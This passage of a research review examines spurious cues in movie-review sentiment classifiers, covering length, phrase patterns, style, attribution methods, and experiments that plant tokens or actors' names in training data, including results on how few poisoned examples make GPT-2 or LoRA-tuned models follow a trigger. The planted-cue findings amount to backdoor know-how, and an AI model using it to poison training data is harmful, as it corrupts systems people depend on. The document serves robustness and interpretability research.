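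Whether LIME captures the effect of review length depends on how it removes words. If it replaces them with a placeholder, every copy of the review has the same length, and the effect of length disappears from the attributions, as it does with integrated gradients. If it deletes them, the copies get shorter, and LIME spreads the effect of length over all the words in the review.

Other tests are needed to determine whether a classifier uses length. Training a classifier on word count alone shows how well length predicts the label in the data. For a model trained on full text, researchers could build a test set in which positive and negative reviews have the same distribution of lengths, and check whether the model does worse on it than on an ordinary test set. They could also compare the model's errors within each label. If it treats length as a sign of a negative review, it should mislabel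 short negative reviews and long positive ones more often than other reviews.

They could also change the length of individual reviews. Cutting off the end is easy but may remove the reviewer's verdict or a typed rating, so a changed prediction might not be due to length. Adding neutral sentences, such as more plot summary, keeps the original opinion. The added text must consist of real words, because BERT normally ignores the blank tokens that programs add to make texts the same length. Trying several kinds of neutral text would also help, in case one resembles favourable or unfavourable reviews.

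*Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (2024) divides reviews by word count to examine the influence of length. This alone can show whether long reviews are harder to classify, but they could be harder even for a classifier that doesn't use length, for instance because they mix praise with complaints.

### How long positive and negative reviews are

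Positive and negative IMDB reviews appear to differ little in length. *A compression based framework for the detection of anomalies* (2019) gives an average of 1,395 characters for positive reviews and 1,295 for negative ones, though these averages may come from a sample of 5,350 reviews. If lengths followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 characters under each label, the best length cut-off would classify only about 52% of reviews correctly. Real review lengths don't follow a bell curve, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that the difference in average length is of little use to an IMDB classifier.

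On sites other than IMDb, negative reviews tend to be longer than positive ones. *Cross-Domain Consumer Review Analysis* (2022) found this in every collection it examined except IMDb, and its comments suggest that those collections included Yelp. *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews* (2021) studied ten collections, including the IMDB dataset and Yelp restaurant reviews, and found that negative texts tended to be longer overall. The difference was statistically significant in six of the ten. Sentences were about the same length in negative and positive texts, so the extra length came mostly from additional sentences.

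Length is therefore a more plausible shortcut on Yelp than on IMDB. But the claim that classifiers use it on either dataset is unsupported, because there seems to be no published test with a length-only classifier, length-matched reviews, truncation or padding. Liusie and colleagues mention a sentiment classifier that relies on length, but only as a hypothetical example.

Classifiers can learn to use length as a cue in other tasks. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, Ravuru and Srivastava found that the second sentence is more likely to be labelled neutral, meaning neither implied nor contradicted by the first, if it is over 1.5 times as long. Editing the sentences to remove this length difference lowered the probability of the neutral label by about 11 percentage points. This figure is an upper limit on the effect of length, because the edits also changed words and sometimes removed other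 cues. Both BERT and RoBERTa met their criterion for using the length cue in all three training runs.

Their ten leading features for IMDB included nothing about length, but that doesn't rule out length as a spurious cue. All ten had an odds ratio above 4, meaning that the odds of the associated label were more than four times as high in reviews with the feature as in those without it. A difference in length as small as the one on IMDB would produce an odds ratio far below 4.

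### Patterns of several words

Some cues are phrases rather than single words. "I lost 90 minutes of my life" is a complaint, although neither "90" nor "minutes" is one by itself. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, looked for such patterns by learning a grammar from the data, which is a set of rules that expand symbols into words or further symbols. If one symbol can produce "30 minutes", "90 minutes" and "2 hours", it represents a category of durations that nobody defined beforehand.

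They trained the grammar on the sentences of IMDB reviews without their labels, allowing it 96 symbols. They then found the most likely structure of each sentence and scored every word or phrase that a symbol had produced by its mutual information with the label:

I(Z; Y) = Σ p(z, y) log[p(z, y) / (p(z)p(y))]

Here Z records whether the pattern occurs in a review, Y is the label, and the sum covers all four combinations of the two. Patterns score higher on this measure when they are both common and closely tied to one label. Friedman and colleagues grouped the highest-scoring patterns by symbol and by the label they were tied to.

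| Pattern | Examples | Reviews | Share with the favoured label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durations | 90 minutes, 2 hours | 1,412 | 76.7% negative |
| Names in negative reviews | Steven Seagal, Uwe Boll | 174 | 95.5% negative |
| Names in positive reviews | Walter Matthau, James Stewart | 751 | 88.6% positive |

In a balanced set of 25,000 reviews, the duration pattern would carry about two and a half times as much information about the label as the negative names, because it occurs much more often. The grammar also grouped ratings typed in different forms, including stars and letter grades.

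The names are useful evidence that people's names correlate with sentiment labels in full IMDB reviews, as in the usual Spielberg example. The percentages probably overstate these correlations, because Friedman and colleagues chose the names for their strong link to a label and calculated the percentages on the same training reviews. Whether a duration is a spurious cue depends on the sentence. "It runs for 90 minutes" is neutral, while "90 minutes I'll never get back" expresses an opinion.

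They tested whether classifiers use any of these patterns on SNLI and on pairs of questions from Quora, but not on IMDB. In SNLI, sentence pairs with opposite verbs, such as "standing" and "sitting", are usually contradictions. BERT correctly classified 99.4% of the opposite-verb pairs that were contradictions, but only 55.6% of those with another label.

They also compared their method with integrated gradients on two SNLI pairs that BERT had misclassified. The attribution scores highlighted five words in each pair without showing how they were connected. In each pair, the grammar identified a prepositional phrase that was present in only one of the two sentences, and deleting it corrected the prediction. Two examples can't establish that the grammar is generally better, but they show that separate word scores can miss how words are connected.

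Pezeshkpour and colleagues found a similar problem with yes/no questions about a passage. They changed questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?" to "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer. BERT's answer changed for only 23% of them. BERT may have relied on the form of the question without using its meaning properly, and a high score on the "same" questions would not have revealed this.

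### Writing style

Style is even harder to detect by scoring words, because it can affect every sentence. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted a style shortcut in Yelp reviews labelled with one to five stars. (This is a different Zhou from the one who studied topics in IMDB and Yelp reviews.) They had Llama 2, a language model from Meta, rewrite the reviews in a formal or a casual style. In the strongest version, the share of formal reviews rose by 25 percentage points per star, from 0% at one star to 100% at five. In a second experiment, they used imitations of Shakespeare and Hemingway instead.

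They tested each trained model on reviews with the same link between style and rating, then on reviews with the link reversed. A model that ignored style should do equally well on both. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five ratings:

| Model | Formal or casual, same link | Formal or casual, reversed | Shakespeare or Hemingway, same link | Shakespeare or Hemingway, reversed |
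|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.612 | 0.397 | 0.605 | 0.271 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.648 | 0.618 | 0.626 | 0.572 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.517 | 0.417 | 0.556 | 0.422 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.646 | 0.395 | 0.515 | 0.432 |

All four models did worse when the link was reversed. The larger Llama 2 model lost more than the smaller one, and Llama 3 lost slightly more than BERT when the styles were formal and casual. Being larger or newer evidently didn't protect a model. These models date from 2018 to 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones.

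The experiment shows that classifiers can learn style as a shortcut, but it doesn't show that they do so on ordinary Yelp reviews. Real one-star reviews aren't all casual, and none of these studies measured how strongly formality is linked to ratings on Yelp. The rewriting may also have changed the sentiment of some reviews, and Zhou and colleagues think this is most likely for the middle ratings.

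They also tested A2R, a method that tries to avoid shortcuts by selecting the sentences that justify a rating. When a planted sentence stated where the reviewer had written the review, F1 fell only from 0.505 to 0.501, because A2R can leave that sentence out. With formal and casual styles, F1 fell from 0.511 to 0.191, a larger loss than BERT's, because every sentence A2R could select has a style.

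Zhou and colleagues used word attribution only for planted words and phrases. When the shortcut was "honestly", its average score in BERT was +1.58 towards five stars. When they used 15 alternatives, such as "frankly speaking", the average fell by about four-fifths, to +0.33 per token. But the loss in F1 from reversing the link between shortcut and rating fell by only about a third, from 0.310 to 0.203. Part of the reason may be that a phrase's influence is divided among several tokens, so an average per token understates the effect of the whole phrase. This problem would be extreme for a style spread over a whole review.

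Ravuru and Srivastava's 2026 procedure can't fill this gap for style, because it considers only features that a short piece of code can mark as present or absent. It can detect length and formatting, and it found both in a collection of chatbot answer pairs with the better answer marked. In one part of the collection, long or heavily formatted answers were more often the rejected ones. They ran this analysis without a trained model, so it shows a correlation in the data but doesn't show that a model uses it as a shortcut.

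## Planted words: what attribution finds and how few examples a model needs

When two attribution methods disagree about a director's name, the scores alone can't show which is right, because nobody knows how much the model used the name. Researchers can test the methods by planting a shortcut. They add a word to the training reviews so that it predicts the label, confirm that the trained model uses it, and then check whether an attribution method gives it a high score. Planting also lets them measure how few examples a model needs before it relies on a name.

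### Why planting gives a known answer

Without a planted word, researchers don't know for certain which words a classifier relies on, so they need a substitute for that knowledge. They can ask people to mark the words that justify a label and compare these with the highest-scoring words. Sarpong and Commey report that methods that do well on other measures often miss the words people marked. This needn't be a fault in the method. If a classifier relies on "7/10" and a person marks "a moving story", a faithful method should give "7/10" the higher score. Other researchers have used changes in the predicted probability, or a simpler model that approximates the classifier. According to Bastings and colleagues, these substitutes have led to conflicting recommendations about which method to use.

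Bastings and colleagues instead planted nonsense tokens that occur in no real review, such as "#0" and "#1". They tested three types of shortcut:

- **Single token:** "#0" makes the label negative and "#1" makes it positive.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third special token is also in the review.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

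They included two-token shortcuts because typed ratings also depend on tokens appearing together. A reader can tell little about a film from a "3" unless it is part of a phrase like "3 out of 10".

To make a planted example, the researchers copied a random review, inserted the tokens at random positions, and set the label according to the shortcut, even if the review clearly expressed the opposite opinion. These examples made up a sixth of the mixed training data. For the two-token shortcuts, they also added single special tokens to some of the ordinary reviews without changing the labels, so a single token didn't predict the label or mark an example as artificial.

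They then trained pairs of models of the same design, one on the mixed data and one on the original data, and tested them on reviews that all contained the shortcut. The models trained on mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time, while those trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. The rest of the text therefore didn't help predict the labels, and the models trained on mixed data must have relied on the planted tokens.

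BERT's accuracy on unmodified IMDB reviews was 93.5% when it was trained on the original data, and only 0.2 points lower on average when it was trained with a shortcut. The usual test score alone would not have revealed that two nonsense tokens could override an entire review.

### How well the methods found the planted tokens

Bastings and colleagues compared many versions of four methods: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME. They used BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, and trained them on IMDB, the single sentences of SST-2, and a collection of toxic comments. Their main measure was precision:

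precision = (number of planted tokens among the k highest-scoring tokens) / k

Here k is the number of tokens in the shortcut, and the result is an average over the test reviews. If a method ranks one token of an ordered pair first and the other tenth, its precision for that review is ½. The results for BERT were as follows:

| Method | SST-2, single | SST-2, in context | SST-2, ordered | IMDB, single | IMDB, in context | IMDB, ordered |
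|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L1 or L2) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

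The gradient norm, one of the simplest methods, worked best for BERT. Reducing the gradient to a single score by taking the mean of its components instead of a norm lowered precision to about 0.4, presumably because positive and negative components cancel out.

Integrated gradients did badly with a baseline of zeros, which Sundararajan and colleagues had recommended for text. It had the same precision as gradient times input, the simpler method it was designed to improve on. Precision for single tokens on IMDB was 0.59 with the zero baseline, 0.99 with BERT's mask token and 0.28 with the padding token. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference, but attributing the predicted probability instead of the model's raw output lowered precision with the mask token from 0.99 to 0.80.

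Precision doesn't show how far down the list a missing token is, so Bastings and colleagues also measured how many tokens someone would have to read, on average, to see the whole shortcut. For the token in context on IMDB, the average was 2 with the gradient norm, the best possible result, and 97 with LIME. LIME is therefore less useful for finding this shortcut than its precision of 0.77 suggests. A developer who read the five highest-scoring words would often see only part of the shortcut, which might predict nothing by itself.

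The methods ranked differently on the LSTM. With ordered pairs on IMDB, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME all had a precision of about 0.8, while the gradient norm had 0.52. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because it has connections that let information bypass layers. They ran each experiment only once, so small differences mean little, but a gap as large as the one between 0.96 and 0.52 is unlikely to be due to chance. The gradient norm's success on BERT doesn't guarantee that it works on today's much larger language models.

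### "Eastwood" and studies that use one method

In one film-review sentence, BERT's score for "eastwood" was highest by gradient norm, lowest by gradient times input, and in between by integrated gradients. Bastings and colleagues grouped LIME's score with the lowest in their paper, but two of them, Katja Filippova and Sebastian Ebert, placed it in the middle in a December 2022 blog post. LIME's score depends on random word deletions and on what replaces the deleted words, so it could have changed between runs.

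The name "eastwood" wasn't planted, so the correct attribution is unknown. The results on planted tokens give some reason to trust the gradient norm for BERT, and so to think the model was sensitive to the name. But the gradient norm can't show which label the name favoured, and it was tested on reviews in which the planted tokens overrode everything else. In this sentence, there may have been no single dominant word. Replacing "eastwood" with other names would be a better test.

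A researcher who used only one attribution method could have concluded that BERT relies on names or that the name hardly mattered, depending on the method. So when a single method finds no names, that is weak evidence that the model ignores them. For example, Haraguchi and colleagues found opinion words but no names when they applied integrated gradients to RoBERTa. Another method or baseline might have given a different result.

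Ebert and colleagues found that gradients were better than integrated gradients at finding typed ratings, but Pezeshkpour and colleagues found the opposite. The results for planted tokens may also explain this disagreement. Bastings and colleagues say that Pezeshkpour's group averaged the gradient, which is a poor choice for BERT. If so, the plain gradient's 64% success rate on ratings understates how well gradients can work.

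Using several methods helps only partly, because they can agree and still be wrong. On BERT, gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same low precision. It would be more useful to plant a cue similar to the suspected one in a copy of the training data, then choose the method that finds it most reliably for that model.

### Whether people can find a planted word

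A high score helps only if the developer who sees it draws the right conclusion. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested this with nine graduate students who had experience with similar models. They planted three types of cue in IMDB training reviews:

- They inserted one of six neutral adjectives before a noun phrase in positive reviews.
- They replaced people's names in positive reviews with one of six common first names.
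- They kept male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones, and changed the others to "they", "them" or "their".

In the test reviews, these words no longer predicted the label, so they could mislead the model. Each student did three tasks, each with a different type of cue and explanation method. In each task, the student looked at ten reviews the model had misclassified and tried to name the planted words and the label those words went with. Students could also type in their own text and see what the model predicted.

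| Explanation shown | Correctly identified cues | Matched them to the right label | Queries to the model | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 100% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6% | 100% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Hybrid | 47.0% | 94.5% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

The hybrid method, training-feature attribution, highlights important words in the influential training reviews. Without the highlighting, most students gave up early, which is understandable because IMDB reviews are long and one could be influential for many reasons.

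Only nine students used each method, so the difference between 47.0% and 31.6% could easily be chance. The students also spent longer on the hybrid tasks and queried the model more often, which may account for some of their success. The comparison didn't include the gradient norm. If integrated gradients gave poor scores in this experiment, as Bastings and colleagues' criticism suggests, a better attribution method might have matched the hybrid.

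Even with the hybrid, students failed to identify the cue more than half the time, though they had considerable advantages over a developer checking an ordinary IMDB classifier. They knew that some word predicted the label, and they saw only misclassified reviews from a test set designed to make the planted words misleading. A developer wouldn't know whether there was a shortcut to find, and most of the classifier's errors might have nothing to do with one.

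### How few names a model needs

The nonsense tokens appeared in a sixth of the training data, far more often than any actor's name appears in IMDB. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted real actors' names in a much smaller share. They used software to find people's names in IMDB reviews, then cut each review to two sentences, chosen from around a name where possible, which gave them 24,862 training excerpts.

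For each model, they picked a "good" actor and a "bad" actor, such as Tom Hanks and Nicolas Cage. They put the good actor's name in some of the positive excerpts and the bad actor's in some of the negative ones, in place of another actor of the same gender. They chose the actors arbitrarily and left the labels unchanged. In the main experiment, they planted names in 0.3% of the training excerpts, or 72 of them. (The paper once gives this as 0.03%, which is a misprint.)

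They then trained GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to answer "A" for negative and "B" for positive. They tested it on about 10,000 other excerpts, each with the original actor, the good actor and the bad actor. The table shows the average accuracy of four models, each trained with a different pair of actors:

| Excerpts | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
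| Positive | 96.78% | 84.09% | 54.30% |
| Negative | 33.43% | 69.91% | 87.41% |

To summarise the harm, Eshuijs and colleagues average the two losses in accuracy from a misleading name:

½ [(84.09 − 54.30) + (69.91 − 33.43)] = 33.1 points

With the good actor's name, the models labelled two-thirds of the negative excerpts positive, up from 30% with the original name. Only the name had changed, so this is direct evidence that it affected the predictions.

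The effect varied a lot between actors. Meryl Streep's name lowered accuracy on negative excerpts from 67.0% to 15.7%, while Morgan Freeman's lowered it from 80.0% to 55.9%. But Eshuijs and colleagues used a separate model for each pair of actors and report only one per pair at each frequency, so the difference could come from the training run rather than the name.

Models trained with names planted in 1% of the excerpts misclassified 93% to 99% of the negative excerpts that mentioned the good actor. At 0.1%, or about 24 excerpts, the names of Freeman and Cate Blanchett lowered accuracy on negative excerpts by about 15 points, but those of Streep and Hanks lowered it by less than one point. Two of the four models had hardly learned this shortcut, which an average over the four would not show.

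At 0.01%, or two or three excerpts, Blanchett's name still lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. So few examples probably don't explain the whole drop. GPT-2 may already have associated her name with praise, either from pretraining or from other IMDB excerpts that mentioned her.

Eshuijs and colleagues also varied the purity of the shortcut, meaning the share of excerpts with the name that have the expected label. At a frequency of 0.1% and a purity of 80%, a misleading name still lowered accuracy by 4 points on average. Names in real IMDB reviews can be at least this one-sided, as in the groups Friedman and colleagues found, and a well-known actor could easily appear in 24 of the 25,000 training reviews. This makes it plausible that some natural names become shortcuts.

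But the two-sentence excerpts probably exaggerate the effect. The sentences around an actor's name often don't include the reviewer's verdict, and the models classified only 77% of the excerpts correctly when the original names were left in. A full review usually contains many more opinion words, which can outweigh a name. Eshuijs and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment on full reviews.

### How GPT-2 used the planted name

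Eshuijs and colleagues then looked for the parts of GPT-2 that carried the name's effect. They ran the model on a positive excerpt twice, once with the bad actor's name and once with a random name of the same gender and number of tokens. They replaced one component's output in the bad-actor run with its output from the random-name run, and measured how much the model's preference between the two labels changed. A large change means that the component carries much of the effect.

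Across 200 excerpts, a few attention heads in the last layers had the largest effects. The most important one attended more to the planted name than to random names. The researchers traced the information these heads used mainly to a part of the first layer that processes each token separately. They propose that this part retrieves some information about the actor, which the late heads turn into a preference for one label.

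To test the explanation, they copied only the activity along this route from the bad-actor run into the random-name run. Accuracy on positive excerpts fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 points when the bad actor's name itself was used. The route therefore accounts for a little over half of the name's effect on positive excerpts. On negative excerpts, where the bad actor's name raised accuracy, it accounts for 69% of the effect.

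Eshuijs and colleagues call this a premature decision, made before the model has processed the whole input. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so what it stores at the actor's name can't depend on later words. The same is true of what it stores at "disappointing", so an early preference for one label doesn't by itself distinguish a shortcut from a genuine sentiment word.

### Tracing the name and switching off its heads

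From these findings, Eshuijs and colleagues developed a new method, head-based token attribution. For each token i, it adds up a product over the important heads:

scoreᵢ = Σ Aᵢ × Dᵢ

Aᵢ is the attention from the last token, where GPT-2 produces its answer, to token i. Dᵢ measures how strongly the information the head would copy from token i favours one label over the other. A token therefore scores high only if it both receives attention and carries label information. Wang's group instead took the sign in their attention ranking from the prediction for the whole review.

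They compared the method with LIME and integrated gradients on 1,000 positive excerpts, each with the bad actor's name and with a random name. A good method should give the planted name higher scores than the random one. The new method and LIME separated the two about equally well by AUC, and both did better than integrated gradients. The new method did best on Cohen's d, which divides the difference between the two average scores by the spread of the scores. A higher Cohen's d makes it easier to choose a cut-off for suspicious names. The new method is also fast because it runs the model once per excerpt, while LIME needs at least a thousand runs.

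However, Eshuijs and colleagues designed the method after studying how GPT-2 processes planted names, then tested it on planted names in GPT-2. This gave it an advantage over general methods. They also left out the gradient norm, which had been the best method for BERT.

Eshuijs and colleagues also tried the methods on ordinary excerpts. In one that ended with "Rating: 4/10", their method scored "10" highest, while LIME chose "vampire" and integrated gradients chose "annoy". In another, their method scored the end of "Tarantino" highest. Both of their method's results fit what people suspect about ratings and directors' names, but as with "eastwood", we can't tell whether they are correct without editing the text. They also warn that their method could highlight a full stop if the model has stored the sentiment of the whole sentence there.

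Switching off the important heads reduced the average drop in accuracy caused by a misleading name from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on excerpts with their original names changed by less than a point, so the model evidently did not need these heads for ordinary classification. The bad actor's name now lowered accuracy on positive excerpts by less than a point, but the good actor's name still lowered it by 11 points on negative ones.

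The remedy may not work as well for naturally occurring names. When Eshuijs and colleagues planted fewer names, the effect involved more parts of the model, and at low frequencies the most important head no longer distinguished the planted name from random ones. If weak natural correlations spread out in the same way, there would be no small set of heads to switch off.

### Single tokens in larger language models

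In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied language models trained with LoRA, a technique that leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. On IMDB, one irrelevant token associated with a label in training was enough to control nearly all predictions. When all 25,000 test reviews contained a token associated with the first label, the model gave that label to 24,686 of them. When they contained a token associated with the other label, it gave that label to 24,488. An unaffected model split the reviews 14,003 to 10,997.

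Every training review with the associated label contained the planted cue, so the cue was much more common than in the GPT-2 experiment. The result shows how completely a classifier can come to rely on a cue, but not how few examples this requires.

Mateos Salles and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. They put a heavier version of the cue in half of the reviews with one label, then measured the gap between accuracy on test reviews with the cue and on clean reviews. With the smallest LoRA setting, the gap was 20.14 points for a model with 22 million parameters and 0.95 points for Llama 3 with 8 billion.

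This doesn't show that the larger model ignored the cue. The cue matched the correct label in these test reviews, so it could only help, and a model that is already right 97% of the time can gain at most 3 percentage points. To find out whether the larger model relied on the cue, the researchers would have to put it in reviews with the opposite label.

They cite a 12.3-point gap for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model as evidence that size offers no protection. If they calculated it in the same way, the model's accuracy on clean reviews was at most 87.7%, about the same as the 2011 bag-of-words classifier. The model may simply have been badly trained for the task.

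### How far planted cues resemble natural ones

Most planted cues predict the label far more reliably than any natural cue. Mateos Salles and colleagues calculated how uncertain the label of an unmodified IMDB review remains when the review is known to contain a particular word. For most words that occur in at least 50 reviews, the label remained very uncertain. However, this measure is not very sensitive to moderate correlations. If 60% of the reviews with a word are positive, the uncertainty is 0.97 bits, compared with 1 bit for a word with no predictive value. IMDB could therefore contain many weak cues, but few single words come close to determining the label.

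Natural cues also have to compete with opinion words. In real IMDB reviews, the text usually agrees with the label, so a model can do well without relying on a name. Bastings and colleagues removed this competition by assigning labels based on the nonsense tokens, regardless of the text. The label contradicted the review in about half of the planted examples, so BERT had to learn to ignore the opinion words whenever the tokens were present. The actor experiment is closer to real reviews because it kept the original labels, although it left few opinion words to compete with the name.

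Typed ratings give some idea of how much this competition matters. They appear in about 12% of IMDB reviews, and when Pezeshkpour and colleagues reversed them, 34% to 38% of BERT's predictions flipped. Misleading actors' names lowered GPT-2's accuracy by a similar 30 to 36 points, although only 0.3% of the training excerpts contained a planted name. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and amounts of training data, but it suggests that short excerpts make a model much easier to mislead than full reviews do.

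A cue that perfectly predicts the label can even prevent a model from learning the task. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) trained a small Qwen model on IMDB reviews after planting a marker in every negative review and no positive one. On test reviews where the marker was equally common under both labels, the model got about 51% right, compared with 87% before this training. It could fit the training labels using the marker alone, without learning anything else from the reviews.

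They also tested a way to remove shortcuts after training, by discarding the smaller components of the weight changes made in training. On four datasets with naturally occurring shortcuts, this cut the accuracy gap by 23% to 68% between examples where the shortcut helps and examples where it misleads, while overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points. On the marked IMDB reviews, the technique helped only by returning the model to its original state. Testing only on the planted marker could therefore have led someone to reject a remedy that works on natural shortcuts. However, the four other datasets weren't about sentiment, so the type of task may account for some of the difference.

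In real reviews, an actor's name also appears alongside other clues. Thirty reviews of the same film may share its title, characters and most of its cast, and a classifier can learn the film's reputation from any of these. Eshuijs and colleagues put their actors' names into unrelated reviews that had only the name in common. This makes the name's effect easy to measure, but the model may also rely on the name more than it would if the reviews shared other clues.

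Ravuru and Srivastava did not confirm that BERT relied on any natural cue for sentiment, and retraining the model to depend less on their candidates didn't help. These results differ sharply from those for the planted tokens, but they provide little evidence about names, which weren't among the IMDB candidates tested.

If an attribution method misses a planted token that decides every prediction, it is unlikely to be reliable for a weaker natural cue. But a method that finds such a token can still miss a name that adds a little to each prediction. In a more realistic test, researchers would plant an actor's name in full IMDB reviews, mostly of a few films, and only 80% or 90% of the reviews with the name would share a label. They could then replace the name to measure its effect and check which attribution methods detect it. None of these studies combined all of these conditions.

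## Rewritten reviews as a test of what the model uses

Editing the test reviews, as Pezeshkpour's group did with typed ratings, gives some evidence of what an existing classifier relies on, and it requires no attribution scores. Planting a word shows only what a newly trained model can learn.

Researchers can reverse the reviewer's opinion and leave everything else alone, which should change the prediction. Removing a suspect word while keeping the opinion should not change it.

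The invented bag-of-words model from the Spielberg example fails both tests. It gives "This Spielberg film was wonderful" a total of +2.1. If an editor replaces "wonderful" with "disappointing", the total falls only to +0.3, so the model still predicts a positive review. If the editor keeps "wonderful" and replaces "Spielberg" with a name that has no weight, the total falls to +0.9. This lowers the probability of "positive" from 89% to 71% without flipping the prediction, so tests that remove a word should record probabilities as well as flips.

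### Reversing the opinion in 2,440 reviews

Kaushik and colleagues left out the longest fifth of the IMDB training reviews to keep the editing manageable, then drew 2,500 from the rest, half positive and half negative. Two crowd workers edited each review, with instructions to make the opposite label fit, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Workers spent about five minutes on each revision and earned 65 cents for it.

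The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%. Sixty reviews had no acceptable revision. For each of the remaining 2,440 reviews, the researchers chose one revision at random, then split the pairs into 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

Some editors swapped adjectives, such as "mind numbing" for "captivating". Others kept favourable words but changed their meaning, for example by turning "is fantastic" into "is supposed to be fantastic" or by putting sarcastic quotation marks around "deep".

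Some editors also changed typed ratings, for instance from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. They evidently saw the rating as part of the opinion, which supports the view that it isn't a spurious cue. These revisions can't show that a classifier relies on ratings alone, because such a classifier would still get the right answer from the edited number.

Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers on the originals, the revisions or both, and tested each on the 488 originals and their revisions. The linear model in the table is a bag-of-words support vector machine. The BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. All figures are percentages of correct predictions.

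| Training reviews | Linear, originals | Linear, revisions | BiLSTM, originals | BiLSTM, revisions | BERT, originals | BERT, revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 revisions | 58.3 | 91.2 | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (about 3,400) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
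| 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and the revisions | 87.8 | 76.2 | 88.7 | 79.5 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

(For the BiLSTM trained on both and tested on originals, the text of the paper gives 81.7% instead of 81.5%.)

When trained on 1,707 original reviews, the linear model and the BiLSTM did little better than guessing on the revised ones. BERT's accuracy fell by only 5.2 points, or about 25 of the 488 reviews. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT benefited from pretraining on a much larger body of text, in which patterns specific to IMDB may not have held.

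Training on more original reviews improved results on the revisions only slowly, if at all. With 19,000 originals, the BiLSTM still had 68.0% accuracy on revisions, and BERT's gap between originals and revisions was 4.9 points, about the same as before. Naive Bayes, a second bag-of-words classifier, got worse on revisions, falling from 47.3% accuracy with 1,707 originals to 42.8% with 19,000. Adding the 1,707 revisions to the 19,000 originals closed the gap for BERT but not for the linear model or the BiLSTM.

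### What an error on a revision shows

If a classifier gives a revised review its old label, the editor's changes had too little effect on the prediction. The cause could be a spurious word that the editor left in the text, such as a director's name or a genre word. It could also be a word that does express sentiment, if the model ignores its context. For example, a bag-of-words model counts "fantastic" as praise both in "is fantastic" and in "is supposed to be fantastic".

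Kaushik and colleagues also measured how well the unedited text predicts the label. They deleted every passage that the editors had changed from the training reviews, trained models on the remaining text, and tested them on complete original reviews. The linear model got 57.8% right and the BiLSTM 60.2%, while BERT got 49.2%, no better than guessing. The remaining text therefore carries some information about the label, even though the editors had shown that it was compatible with either label.

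These results make it doubtful that leftover spurious words explain the linear model's entire drop from 80% to 51%. If the unedited text predicts the label so weakly, that text shouldn't easily outweigh a clear change of opinion. The model presumably also misread many of the editors' additions, particularly sarcasm and qualifications. The comparison is rough, because deleting passages also removes context that helps a model learn.

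Accuracy on revisions is therefore a good measure of whether a classifier follows the opinion in a review, but a poor way to find the cause when it doesn't. Researchers could test a particular name by replacing it in both the original and the revision. If the errors on revisions then disappeared, the name would be the likely cause.

### How genre words lose their weight

A bag-of-words model allows a more specific check because its weights show exactly how it uses each word. Besides "horror" and "romantic", the linear models trained on the original IMDB reviews gave large weights to other words with no obvious sentiment. These included "life", "lives", "my" and "both" on the positive side and "script", "minutes", "your" and "jesus" on the negative side. When Kaushik and colleagues trained on the original and revised reviews together, these words no longer predicted sentiment.

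Where the editors keep a spuriously correlated word, the revised reviews reverse its correlation with the label. Pooling the revised and original reviews cancels the correlation, so weighting the word does not help a linear model predict the label.

Kaushik and colleagues overstate their case when they write that the editors never changed these words because they were irrelevant to the sentiment. Their list of negative words includes "even", which was also among the words that editors most often removed from negative reviews. One of their sample edits adds a remark about having no reason to watch "past 10 minutes", so at least one editor used "minutes" to express an opinion. Friedman's group likewise found that durations occur mostly in negative reviews, sometimes as complaints. The evidence is more convincing for "horror" and "romantic", which name kinds of film.

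The result shows that spurious correlations in IMDB affect linear models and that revisions can remove the effect. It doesn't show the same for BERT, which has no single weight per word.

### Revisions written by experts

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed that researchers who know a dataset well should write the revisions themselves and use them only for testing. A contrast set is a test example plus one or more slightly edited versions, usually with a different correct label. The edits should be small enough to preserve any artefacts in the original, so a model that relies on them will get the edited version wrong.

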